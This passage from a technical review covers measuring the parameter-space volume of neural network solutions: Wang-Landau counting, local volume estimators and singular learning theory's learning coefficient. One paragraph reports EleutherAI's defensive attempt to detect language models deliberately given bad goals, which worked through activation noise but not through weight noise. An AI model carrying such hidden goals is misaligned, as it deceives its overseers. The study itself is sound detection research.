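4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor f, and add 1 to the cell's count of visits.

The factor f starts at e, about 2.72. When the least visited cell has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, the algorithm resets the counts and replaces f with its square root. It stops when f is extremely close to 1.

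Suppose there are only two cells, one with 1,000 times as many settings as the other. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in the larger cell. But each visit raises that cell's estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the larger cell has had seven more visits than the smaller one, its estimate is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as high, and the walk divides its time about evenly. The ratio of the estimates is then roughly the ratio of the true sizes. Reducing f makes the estimate more precise.

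This gives the relative sizes of the cells, and from them the test accuracy that a randomly drawn fitting network would most probably have. Such estimates take a lot of computing. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. They also restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a range of test accuracy 10 percentage points wide. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps in each walk.

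### Cases where typical networks do better than trained ones

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) applied the Wang-Landau method to a small artificial problem. The training set has 40 points, 20 on each arm of a two-armed spiral, and a network has to tell which arm a point is on from its position. The largest network had four hidden layers of eight units and only 258 parameters.

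He measured volume as entropy, physicists' term for the logarithm of the number or volume of states. For each value of the training loss, he averaged the test accuracy of all networks with that loss, weighted by volume. He compared this average with the test accuracy of 100 networks he had trained with Adam to the same loss.

| Hidden layers and units per layer | Training loss | Trained networks | Average by volume |
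|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 6 | 0.152 | 71% | 83% |
| 3 layers of 6, trained longer | 0.082 | 74% | 85% |
| 4 layers of 8 | 0.045 | 74% | 86% |
| 4 layers of 8, trained longer | 0.006 | 78% | 87% |

The typical networks did better than the trained ones in all eight cases he tested, by 9 to 12 percentage points, which is the reverse of what Peleg and Hein found. On this problem, the result supports the claim that good solutions take up most of the architecture's fitting volume, but it contradicts the claim that training samples in proportion to volume. If training did so, the last two columns would match.

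Some of the typical networks' advantage in this comparison may come from a limit on their weights. This weakness is related to the dispute over normalised loss. To keep the volume finite, Ge Zhang limited each parameter to a range, about −0.71 to 0.71 for layers of eight units, but describes no such limit for the trained networks. A network with small weights can reach a very low loss only by separating the classes clearly, whereas one with large weights can do so by scaling up its outputs.

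In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to four machine-learning tasks, including classification and the prediction of numerical values. The networks had up to a million parameters, far too many for a random walk that changes weights without using the slope of the loss. The researchers therefore combined the Wang-Landau method with molecular dynamics, which physicists use to simulate moving particles. The combined method treats each parameter as a particle moving along a line, and the slope of the loss acts as a force on it.

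They found that the states with the largest volume at a low training loss generally performed better than networks trained by conventional methods such as SGD, and called this the high-entropy advantage. Pakman and colleagues describe the result a little more cautiously, writing that in many of the models the volume peaks at a test performance similar to or better than that of highly optimised SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

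The advantage may also extend to robustness. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, by training them to memorise new data with wrong answers. Networks sampled by volume kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. Solutions that do equally well on a test can therefore respond differently to further training.

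### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why Guess and Check had favoured SGD while the entropy measurements favoured typical networks. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images and Yang and colleagues far more, so Pakman and colleagues measured training sets of sizes in between. Their networks classified images into all ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. The smallest of the three networks, the base model, had about 76,000 weights. The weights take only two values, so rescaling a layer is impossible and the dispute over normalised loss does not arise.

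The table gives their results for the base model. The column for random networks shows the test accuracy at which the volume of fitting networks peaks. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the test error of the random networks divided by that of the networks trained with gradient descent on the full training set.

| Data | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
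|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks with more data. They think the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture matters more as the data rule out more solutions.

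The gap in percentage points shrank on both data sets, partly because it has to get smaller as both methods approach 100%. The ratio of the random model's errors to the trained model's does not have this limitation. For the base network, it rose on MNIST from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600, but fell on Fashion-MNIST from 1.7 to 1.4. Including the deeper and wider networks, the ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

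The ratios are also uncertain. Test accuracy for the trained Fashion-MNIST base model at 600 images varied by about 4 points between runs, so the ratio could be anywhere between about 1.2 and 1.7. With small batches instead of the full training set, the ratio for the MNIST base model fell from 1.6 to 1.4, so even the direction of the trend can depend on the training method.

Neither measure directly shows whether SGD samples in proportion to volume. That would require knowing what share of the fitting networks are as accurate as the trained ones. Pakman and colleagues found that the volume became more tightly concentrated around its peak as the data grew, so a gap of a given size became more improbable. If the volume follows a bell curve, the logarithm of this improbability grows with the curvature at the peak times the square of the gap. For the MNIST base model, the gap was 2.2 times smaller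 at 600 images than at 30. If the curvature rose more than fivefold, the trained networks became less typical of the fitting volume even though the gap shrank.

Other evidence that the amount of data matters comes from Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD matched the posterior much more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the conflict that Pakman and colleagues wanted to resolve. Ge Zhang's spiral problem had only 40 training points, about as few as Peleg and Hein used, yet typical networks did better on it than trained ones. The spiral was a much simpler problem, and Zhang compared networks with equal loss instead of accepting any network without training errors. Either difference could matter as much as the number of examples.

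The experiment also differs from ordinary training. Networks with two-valued weights have no gradient in the usual sense, so Pakman and colleagues trained them with BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight and uses only its sign when computing the output. All the runs, including those labelled SGD, used Adam to update these numbers. The SGD runs differed from the gradient descent runs only in using small batches. If Scherlis and Belrose are right that adaptive optimisers are less sensitive to volume, plain SGD might have come closer to the random networks. Full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 cases. The largest training set had 600 images, one hundredth of the usual MNIST training set.

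### Width and depth

Changing a network's size is another way to separate the two biases. A change that affects random and trained networks alike probably acts through the architecture, while one that affects only trained networks acts through the optimiser. Peleg and Hein applied this reasoning to LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10.

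Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. For random networks, width made almost no difference to test accuracy or to the probability of fitting the training data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins, meaning decision boundaries further from the images. Good solutions also existed in the narrowest networks, since SGD found them with 400 training images, but it failed to find them with the smaller training sets.

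Depth had the opposite effect. Random networks did worse with more layers, and trained networks did worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, which seems to produce more complex functions as layers are added. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks work well when there is enough data.

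Other experiments disagree about what width and depth do to random networks:

| Experiment | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, pairs of image classes | Almost none | Worse |
| Ge Zhang, spiral | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues, ten image classes | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

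The theory of Alexander and colleagues suggests why depth could help or hurt. Depth helped in their case because the preference it created happened to suit the true table, but that preference may not suit other tasks. Ge Zhang called his result for width counter-intuitive and did not determine its cause.

Peleg and Hein's results may also explain the exception that Yang and colleagues found. The high-entropy advantage was more pronounced in narrower networks. If SGD improves with width but random draws do not, any lead they have in narrow networks will shrink and eventually disappear as width increases.

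## Measuring the volume around a single trained network

Counting networks across all of parameter space, as Pakman and colleagues did, takes so much computing that researchers have managed it only for fairly small models. Measuring the region around one trained network takes far less, and it works for language models with tens of millions of parameters. In most of these measurements, networks that have learned more sit in smaller regions, whether or not what they learned helps on new data, so a small region can accompany good or bad generalisation. The usual method also underestimates volume by an enormous factor.

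### Distances in random directions

The method comes from Huang and colleagues. It starts from a trained network with n parameters and has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move away from the trained network in that direction until the training loss reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.1. Call the distance r.
3. Raise r to the power n.
4. Repeat this for many directions (they used 3,000), average the results, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

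As a formula,

V = ωₙ E[rⁿ], with ωₙ = π^(n/2) / Γ(1 + n/2)

where E[rⁿ] is the average over all directions, ωₙ is the volume of the ball, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The power n appears because the directions divide the region into thin cones that meet at the trained network, and the volume of a cone of fixed angle grows as the nth power of its length. In a square with sides of length 2, for example, the distance r from the centre to the edge varies between 1 and about 1.41, and r² averages 4/π over all directions. Multiplying by π, the area of a circle of radius 1, gives 4, the area of the square.

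To reduce the problem of rescaled layers, Huang and colleagues measured distances relative to the size of the weights in each filter, the group of weights that produces one of a layer's output signals.

Poisoning varies a network's test accuracy by adding a loss term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. Giving this term more weight lowers test accuracy, while the network still fits its training data. On both images of house numbers and a two-armed spiral known as the swiss roll, the estimated volume fell as test accuracy fell.

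Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a badly generalising network has its decision boundary very close to the training points, so a small change in the weights puts some of those points on the wrong side. Such networks are not hard to find. On the swiss roll, they started the poisoned training from points all along the path of an ordinary SGD run and found a bad network nearby each time.

### Why the estimate comes out too small

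The method measures only the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach. In the two-weight model, where every point on the curve ab = 1 fits, straight lines from (1, 1) reach an area of about 0.24 when the tolerance is 0.1. The strip around the branch of the curve through (1, 1) has an area of about 0.9 inside the square from −10 to 10, and the strip continues forever beyond the square. Fan and colleagues suggest that a local measure may still be more useful than the full volume, because test loss can vary greatly across a single connected region of low training loss.

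The method also wrongly gives a finite estimate for infinite regions, such as those around networks with unused weights. A random direction almost never points exactly along an unused weight, so every measured distance is finite.

Even when the region is finite and straight lines reach all of it, a few rare directions dominate the average, because raising distances to the power n turns small differences into enormous ones. The average over 3,000 directions is therefore close to the largest value divided by 3,000, and nearly all the volume may lie in unsampled directions.

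Scherlis and Belrose point out that the estimator is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions is the true volume of the region that straight lines reach. But any single estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. A simpler example is a method that returns a million times the right answer with probability one in a million, and zero otherwise. It is also unbiased, but almost everyone who uses it gets zero.

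Suppose an ellipsoid in a million dimensions extends 10 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the other half. Its volume is 500,000 orders of magnitude larger than that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the edge to about 1.41 units. Estimating the volume from this distance gives a result only about 148,000 orders of magnitude larger than the ball, which is too small by about 352,000 orders. Estimates from different directions typically vary by a few hundred orders of magnitude, so sampling thousands more would barely help. In general, the distance to the edge in a random direction depends mostly on the short axes, while the true volume depends equally on all of them.

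Fan and colleagues accept that the absolute volumes are unreliable but argue that comparisons between networks are sound if the differences are larger than the errors. Their results changed little when they used 50 directions instead of 500, lowered the loss threshold, or did not adjust for the size of the weights. These checks make random noise an unlikely explanation of the differences, but they do not rule out an error that is larger for one network than for the other.

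Such an error can reverse a comparison. In the earlier example of two minima in a million dimensions, the first was ten times narrower than the second in 1,000 directions and 1% wider in all the others. Its true volume is about 3,300 orders of magnitude larger than the second's, but a typical random line would give an estimate about 16,600 orders of magnitude smaller, because the 1,000 narrow directions shorten almost every line. Differences between trained networks often run to tens of thousands of orders of magnitude, but even differences that large don't guarantee the correct ranking if the networks differ in this way.

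Large errors are nearly always underestimates. Because the estimator is unbiased and never negative, the chance that it is too large by a factor of at least 10ᵐ is at most one in 10ᵐ. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude would be too small to notice here, and its probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each estimate can therefore serve as a lower bound. If two unbiased methods give different estimates for the same region, the larger one is almost certainly better.

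### Regions of similar behaviour

One of Scherlis and Belrose's three changes to the method was to bound the region by KL divergence instead of loss. The divergence measures how much a network's outputs differ from those of the trained network, and their usual threshold was an average of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Calculating it requires inputs but no correct answers. Because the divergence is always zero at the trained network itself, the method works at any stage of training. They also expected these regions to be more compact than those defined by loss.

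Their second change was to measure volume by the distribution of starting weights. They integrated the probability density along each line as far as the edge of the region instead of computing rⁿ, so a line that never reaches an edge adds only a finite amount.

Their third change, preconditioning, samples flat directions more often and corrects for the resulting bias. They draw a random direction u and multiply it by a matrix P, which stretches it along flat directions and shrinks it along steep ones while preserving volume. For plain volume, they then divide each result by the nth power of the length of Pu, which keeps the estimator unbiased.

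For the ellipsoid above, the ideal P stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor. In the new coordinates the ellipsoid is a ball, so every direction gives the exact volume.

For a real network, the ideal P would come from the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a big model. Scherlis and Belrose instead used the running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already keeps. Parameters with small gradients can usually change without much effect. In a network with 4,810 parameters, where they could compute the full Hessian, preconditioning with it was surprisingly little better than no preconditioning, while methods that treated each parameter separately gave much larger volume estimates. They suspect the flattest directions right at the trained network are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region.

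The largest model they measured was Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated the probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves like it at 1 in 10^360,000,000, based on the model's predictions for 20 passages of text, about 11,000 tokens in all. Preconditioning raised the estimate by much more than extra sampling plausibly could have, but no one knows how far it still is from the true value.

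When Scherlis and Belrose lowered the threshold, the volume around Pythia shrank roughly as the threshold to the power n/2, as it would if the divergence rose quadratically in every direction. They suggest that the choice of KL divergence or the Gaussian may be responsible. The use of random lines could also produce this result, even if many directions are flat. Almost every random line has some component in a steep direction, so the divergence along it grows with the square of the distance. The distance to the edge then shrinks as the square root of the threshold, and the volume estimate, which scales with the nth power of that distance, shrinks as the threshold to the power n/2.

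### Volume as a length of description

Scherlis and Belrose also interpret local volume as a measure of how much information a network contains. As with function volume, a region with a smaller share of the starting distribution takes more bits to specify.

The principle of minimum description length favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model itself and to describe the data with its help. Suppose two networks fit the training labels so well that each needs only 100 further bits to reproduce them. If the first network's region takes 5,000 bits to specify and the second's takes 8,000, the totals are 5,100 and 8,100, so the principle favours the first network, whose region is larger. Scherlis and Belrose therefore predicted that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalise better would have larger regions.

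For Pythia 31M the figure is about 1.2 billion bits, or roughly 39 bits per parameter. A standard single-precision number takes 32 bits, so listing the weights would take fewer bits. Part of the excess may come from weights that grew during training, because the starting distribution makes large weights improbable. The excess may also mean that the true volume is much larger than the estimate.

They tested the prediction on a version of ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR10 with and without poisoning. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller region, with or without preconditioning. The difference also appeared when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, which both networks classified equally well. Without preconditioning, though, a single direction in which the region extended unusually far accounted for nearly all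 of the normal network's estimated volume.

For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger region, even though it did worse on new images. This changed at about step 30,000, when its performance on new images began to separate sharply from the normal network's. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first slowed learning and only later caused overfitting.

Pythia's local volume also shrank throughout training, quickly at first and then along a smooth curve. We would expect this if local volume falls as a network acquires information. Language models usually get better at predicting new text during training, so here too the volume shrank while the model was improving.

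Later experiments with the measure gave disappointing results. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, measured the regions around untrained networks with different depths, weight sizes and types of unit. Teney and colleagues had found that larger weights and more layers make many random networks compute more complex functions, so the regions around such networks should have been smaller, but they were not. The group also trained networks on modular addition. Networks with ReLUs had similar local volumes to those with GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but more of the GELU networks learned the rule.

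In another follow-up, EleutherAI tried to detect language models that had deliberately been given bad goals, reasoning that their behaviour might be more fragile. Adding noise to the models' internal signals distinguished them well from normal models, but adding noise to the weights, as the volume method does, barely did. Local volume also failed to identify unusual inputs. Flagging inputs with small volumes scored 0.38, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.76 for the best alternative. The group said it had no plans to continue this research.

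### Wrong labels and more data

Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. In another experiment, they trained some networks on additional examples with wrong labels. In both experiments, they measured the regions by the loss on the original examples, which all the networks fit.

Fan and colleagues started with 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images and added wrongly labelled ones. As in Huang and colleagues' work, the networks trained with wrong labels had smaller regions and generalised worse. Adding only about 3% more images made a noticeable difference, except in a few of the CIFAR10 runs.

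Adding correctly labelled images also made the regions smaller, but these networks generalised better. Measured on a training set of 60 MNIST images, the region around a network trained on only those 60 was larger than the region around one trained on all 60,000, whether judged by the longest, average or shortest distance to the edge. The network trained on 60 images classified 67.5% of test images correctly, compared with 97.7% for the one trained on 60,000.

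Both results may arise because every example a network has to fit rules out some nearby settings of its weights, whether the label is right or wrong. The region therefore shrinks either way, while test accuracy rises with correct labels and falls with wrong ones. This explanation also weakens the evidence from poisoning, since a poisoned network has to produce particular answers on extra examples and might have a smaller region for that reason alone. The number of examples isn't the only factor, however, because wrong labels shrank the region more than the same number of correct ones. Correct labels probably rule out fewer settings, since the network would already have given many of those answers.

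On image tasks, Fan and colleagues found that the regions shrink in a regular way. They measured each network on its own training set and found that the longest distance to the edge follows a power law,

r_max ∝ D^α

where D is the number of training examples and α is a negative constant. The law held from 0.1% of the data to all of it. The table gives some of their results for fully connected and convolutional networks. The third column, worked out from α, is the share of the distance lost with ten times as much data.

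| Data and network | α | Distance lost | Test accuracy with 0.1% / 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 34% | 67.5% / 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 18% | 70.5% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | −0.34 | 54% | 19.7% / 52.8% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | −0.23 | 42% | 23.0% / 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 58% | 63.9% / 88.2% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so a 34% drop in distance with each tenfold increase in data reduces its estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

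On each kind of image, the networks that generalised better lost less distance. Fan and colleagues suggest that a well-suited architecture makes the loss on a small data set more like the loss on all possible data, so further examples change it less. But α also depends on the measurement method. For the fully connected MNIST network, using a loss threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.1 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26. Leaving out the adjustment for weight size changed it to −0.09, as large a difference as switching to a convolutional network made.

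No power law held for the swiss roll or for arithmetic modulo 97, the two tasks in which training did not always find the largest region. Small differences make these cases hard to interpret. On the swiss roll, the choice of loss threshold could change which region seemed larger. In modular arithmetic, the region kept shrinking during long training runs in which test accuracy eventually rose.

Among networks trained on the same MNIST data, smaller batches led to larger regions and higher test accuracy. When only the random initialisation varied, the relation between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. We therefore learn little about which of two networks generalises better by comparing their volumes, unless we also know how their training differed.

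### From one region to the volume hypothesis

The image results support the idea that training favours large regions but contradict the idea that the largest regions generalise best. One network fits all 60 MNIST training images and has 97.7% test accuracy, but training on those images does not find it. Fan and colleagues propose that training misses such networks because their regions are too small. More data helps by ruling out the larger regions around worse networks, until the region around a good one is the largest left.

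An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that training can miss a simple solution for a similar reason. They placed red and blue points in rings, so that a circle would separate them, and then moved the two innermost rings very close together. Any circle now had to pass close to many points, so a small change in the weights would misclassify some of them. SGD found irregular boundaries instead, which isolated individual red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. Huang and colleagues inferred that the circular solution had a small volume but did not report measuring it.

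Neither explanation can be established without counting the regions, because many small regions can have more total volume than one large region. Reordering the hidden units does not change the comparison, because it gives good and worse networks with the same layers equally many copies. For the MNIST network, which has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, that is about 10⁷²² copies each. To reverse a volume difference of thousands of orders of magnitude, regions containing good networks would have to outnumber those containing worse networks by at least the same factor, not counting reordered copies.

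Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the starting points instead, by estimating the probability of the region around a starting point from which training leads to a given behaviour. This estimate would be close to the probability that training produces that behaviour, which could then be compared with the volume of the region where training ends.

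## Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

Local volume is the size of a region of parameter space where the loss is below a fixed threshold. The learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, is an exponent that describes how fast such a region shrinks as the threshold falls. It helps determine which solutions Bayesian learning favors. Researchers can now estimate it in trained networks, and it often changes when a network learns something new, but nobody has shown that it determines where SGD ends up.

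### Where curvature fails

When the loss around a minimum is shaped like a bowl, the Hessian determines the volume of the region where the loss is within c of its minimum. This region extends a distance proportional to √(c/h) in a direction with curvature h, so in d dimensions its volume is proportional to c^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of all the curvatures. If any curvature is zero, this formula gives an infinite volume. The true volume then depends on higher-order terms of the loss, which the Hessian does not include.

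Directions of zero curvature are common at the minima of a neural network's loss. Scaling up one ReLU layer and scaling down the next to compensate leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction at a minimum. Changing the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero also leaves the loss unchanged. Statisticians call a model singular if different parameter settings can give the same predictions, or if some small change in the parameters has no first-order effect on the predictions.

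The table compares four losses that depend on two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1. All four reach their minimum of zero at the origin.

| Loss | Curvatures at the origin | Area where loss is below 0.0001 | Area where loss is below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 |
| x² | 2 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| x²y² | 0 and 0 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

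The losses x² + y⁴ and x² have the same Hessian at the origin, but the low-loss region for x² is about 11 times as large as the one for x² + y⁴ at the higher threshold, and about 36 times as large at the lower one. The two-weight model has the loss x²y² when the target is the line y = 0. The low-loss region for x²y² is a cross along the two axes, with about 700 times the area of the disc for x² + y² at the higher threshold.

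### Volume as a power of the threshold

Watanabe proved that under fairly general conditions the volume takes the form

V(c) ≈ k c^λ (ln(1/c))^(m−1)

as the threshold c approaches zero. Here λ is the learning coefficient, k is a constant, and m is a whole number, usually 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so λ is 1 for x² + y². It is 3/4 for x² + y⁴ and 1/2 for x². For x²y² the exact area is 4√c(1 + ½ ln(1/c)), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

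In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply this definition to a small ball around one minimum. They interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time the threshold halves. When λ is lower, the region's volume shrinks more slowly, as if the model had only 2λ parameters.

The exponent λ also avoids the rescaling problem that affects sharpness, because smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. In the two-weight model, the networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have sharpness 4 and about 200, respectively, but both have λ = 1/2. The constant k can still differ between them.

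Exact values of λ are hard to derive, but they are known for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and for a few other models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, finds the exact value at certain points of networks with polynomial activations. At those points, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. The same formula is correct for the two-weight model, which has one rescaling symmetry.

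### The trade-off between loss and degeneracy

The Bayesian posterior multiplies each setting's prior density by e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is now the average loss per example. This factor falls by a factor of e whenever the loss rises by 1/n. Apart from a constant, the posterior probability of a region is therefore e^(−nL) at its minimum times the volume within 1/n of that minimum, which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m is 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

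F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and the posterior prefers the region where F is lower.

More data can move the posterior abruptly from a simpler solution to a more accurate one. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the lower λ adds 69 to A's log posterior probability relative to B's, and the higher loss subtracts 10. A is then e⁵⁹, or more than 10²⁵, times as probable as B. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. With 20,000, B is nearly 10⁴⁴ times as probable as A.

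*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives theoretical values for a small network that reconstructs six numbers from two hidden units. One solution arranges the weights of five of the six inputs as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon fixes three more parameters, each adding one half to λ. According to the formula, the posterior should give the pentagon more probability up to about 445 examples, and the hexagon more after that. With so few examples, the terms the formula leaves out could change the 445 figure considerably.

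### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing a trained network's weights and recording how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the trained network.
2. Take many small gradient steps on random batches, adding random noise to each step and a pull back towards the starting point.
3. Discard the early steps and average the training loss over the rest.
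4. Subtract the loss of the trained network and multiply by n/ln n.

The noise makes this a form of Langevin dynamics. Its strength is chosen so that the walk's probability of visiting a setting with excess loss c is proportional to e^(−cn/ln n). If the volume grows as c^λ, the average excess loss is then λ ln n/n, so multiplying it by n/ln n gives λ. For example, if a network has 50,000 training examples and its loss averages 0.05 above the starting value, the estimate is about 231.

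Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and its estimates closely matched the theoretical values. They also applied it to ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss of about zero.

Nobody knows the true λ of a ResNet18, so these estimates are useful only for comparing similar networks. They also depend on the settings of the random walk, including the strength of the pull. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" and tunes the walk for stability. Scherlis and Belrose object that the pull is ad hoc and that the walk can take many passes through the data, whereas their volume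 estimates need only a few samples.

### Stages of training

Estimates of λ can also reveal changes during training that are hard to see in the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They split training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model had learned.

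| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms parts that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

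A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It did not use the examples for the first 1,000 steps but had learned to use them by step 40,000. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, λ fell substantially. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall.

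Runs from other random starts went through similar stages. In the second model, Hessian measures did not show the boundaries clearly. But the researchers looked for matching changes only after drawing the boundaries, and a model that is learning many things will show some change in almost any long interval. They also say they have not established a causal link.

In the usual Bayesian account, more data moves the posterior to solutions with lower loss and higher λ, so the falls in λ are another puzzle. A fall in λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say the stages where λ falls are not yet fully explained.

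### Does the theory apply to SGD?

The main objection is that singular learning theory describes the Bayesian posterior, and SGD is not in general a Bayesian sampler. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) lists SGD and Bayesian learning as different methods and notes that the Bayesian method is the best understood for singular models. The theory also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas a training run usually takes many steps on a fixed set of examples. Its theorems concern minima of the expected loss on all possible data, and a network that has memorised its training set may not be near one.

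Scherlis and Belrose raise a separate problem. λ describes only how volume changes at very small thresholds, but they want to compare the volume itself, which also depends on the constant k. In high dimensions, k can matter far more than λ. Suppose one region is 1% wider than another in a million directions, which makes its k about 10⁴³²¹ times as large. If the wider region's λ is higher by 10, the narrower region has more volume only at thresholds below about 10⁻⁴³². At a threshold of 1/50,000, which corresponds to 50,000 examples, λ would have to differ by about 920 for the narrower region to have more volume.

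In practice, the estimator uses larger thresholds. In the example with an estimate of 231, it measures how volume changes at losses around 0.05 above the minimum. Thresholds of this size are more relevant to real training, but Watanabe's theorems no longer guarantee that the estimate is the true λ. We also can't determine the volume from its rate of change at one threshold.

Proponents have several replies. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, argue that noisy SGD with a constant step size can often approximate a form of the posterior. They use the theory to identify which solutions are preferred, and experiments to find when SGD moves between them. *Patterning* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. Hoogland and colleagues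 cite some direct evidence about SGD from the toy model with the pentagon and hexagon, in which both SGD and Bayesian inference jump between solutions, and the estimated λ jumps with them.

These replies make it reasonable to measure λ in networks trained by SGD, but they do not show that SGD finds solutions because their λ is low. The ResNet18 results have the same limitation, since a higher learning rate could lower λ and improve accuracy independently. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not yet fully connect the posterior to SGD.

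### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves on new data while its training accuracy hardly changes. Researchers first reported it in modular arithmetic. Grokking is hard to explain in terms of volume, because the explanation has to account for why a single run first finds a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly, and only much later finds one that generalises well.

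Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network moves from a memorising region with high λ to a generalising region with lower λ. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs on addition modulo 53, and estimated λ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate rose to a peak after the networks had memorised the training data, then fell as accuracy on new data rose sharply.

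Their theoretical formulas give less support to this account. For networks of this size, the formula for memorising solutions gives a λ of at most 27,136, while the general formula for solutions that have learned features gives 80,896. The account requires the memorising solutions to have the higher λ. However, the two values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. Each unit contributes 79 to the general formula, so λ would fall below 27,136 if the network used fewer than 344 of its 1,024 units. But they found that the final λ grew in proportion to width, and inferred that wider networks are not just small solutions with redundant units added. The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes from the experiments.

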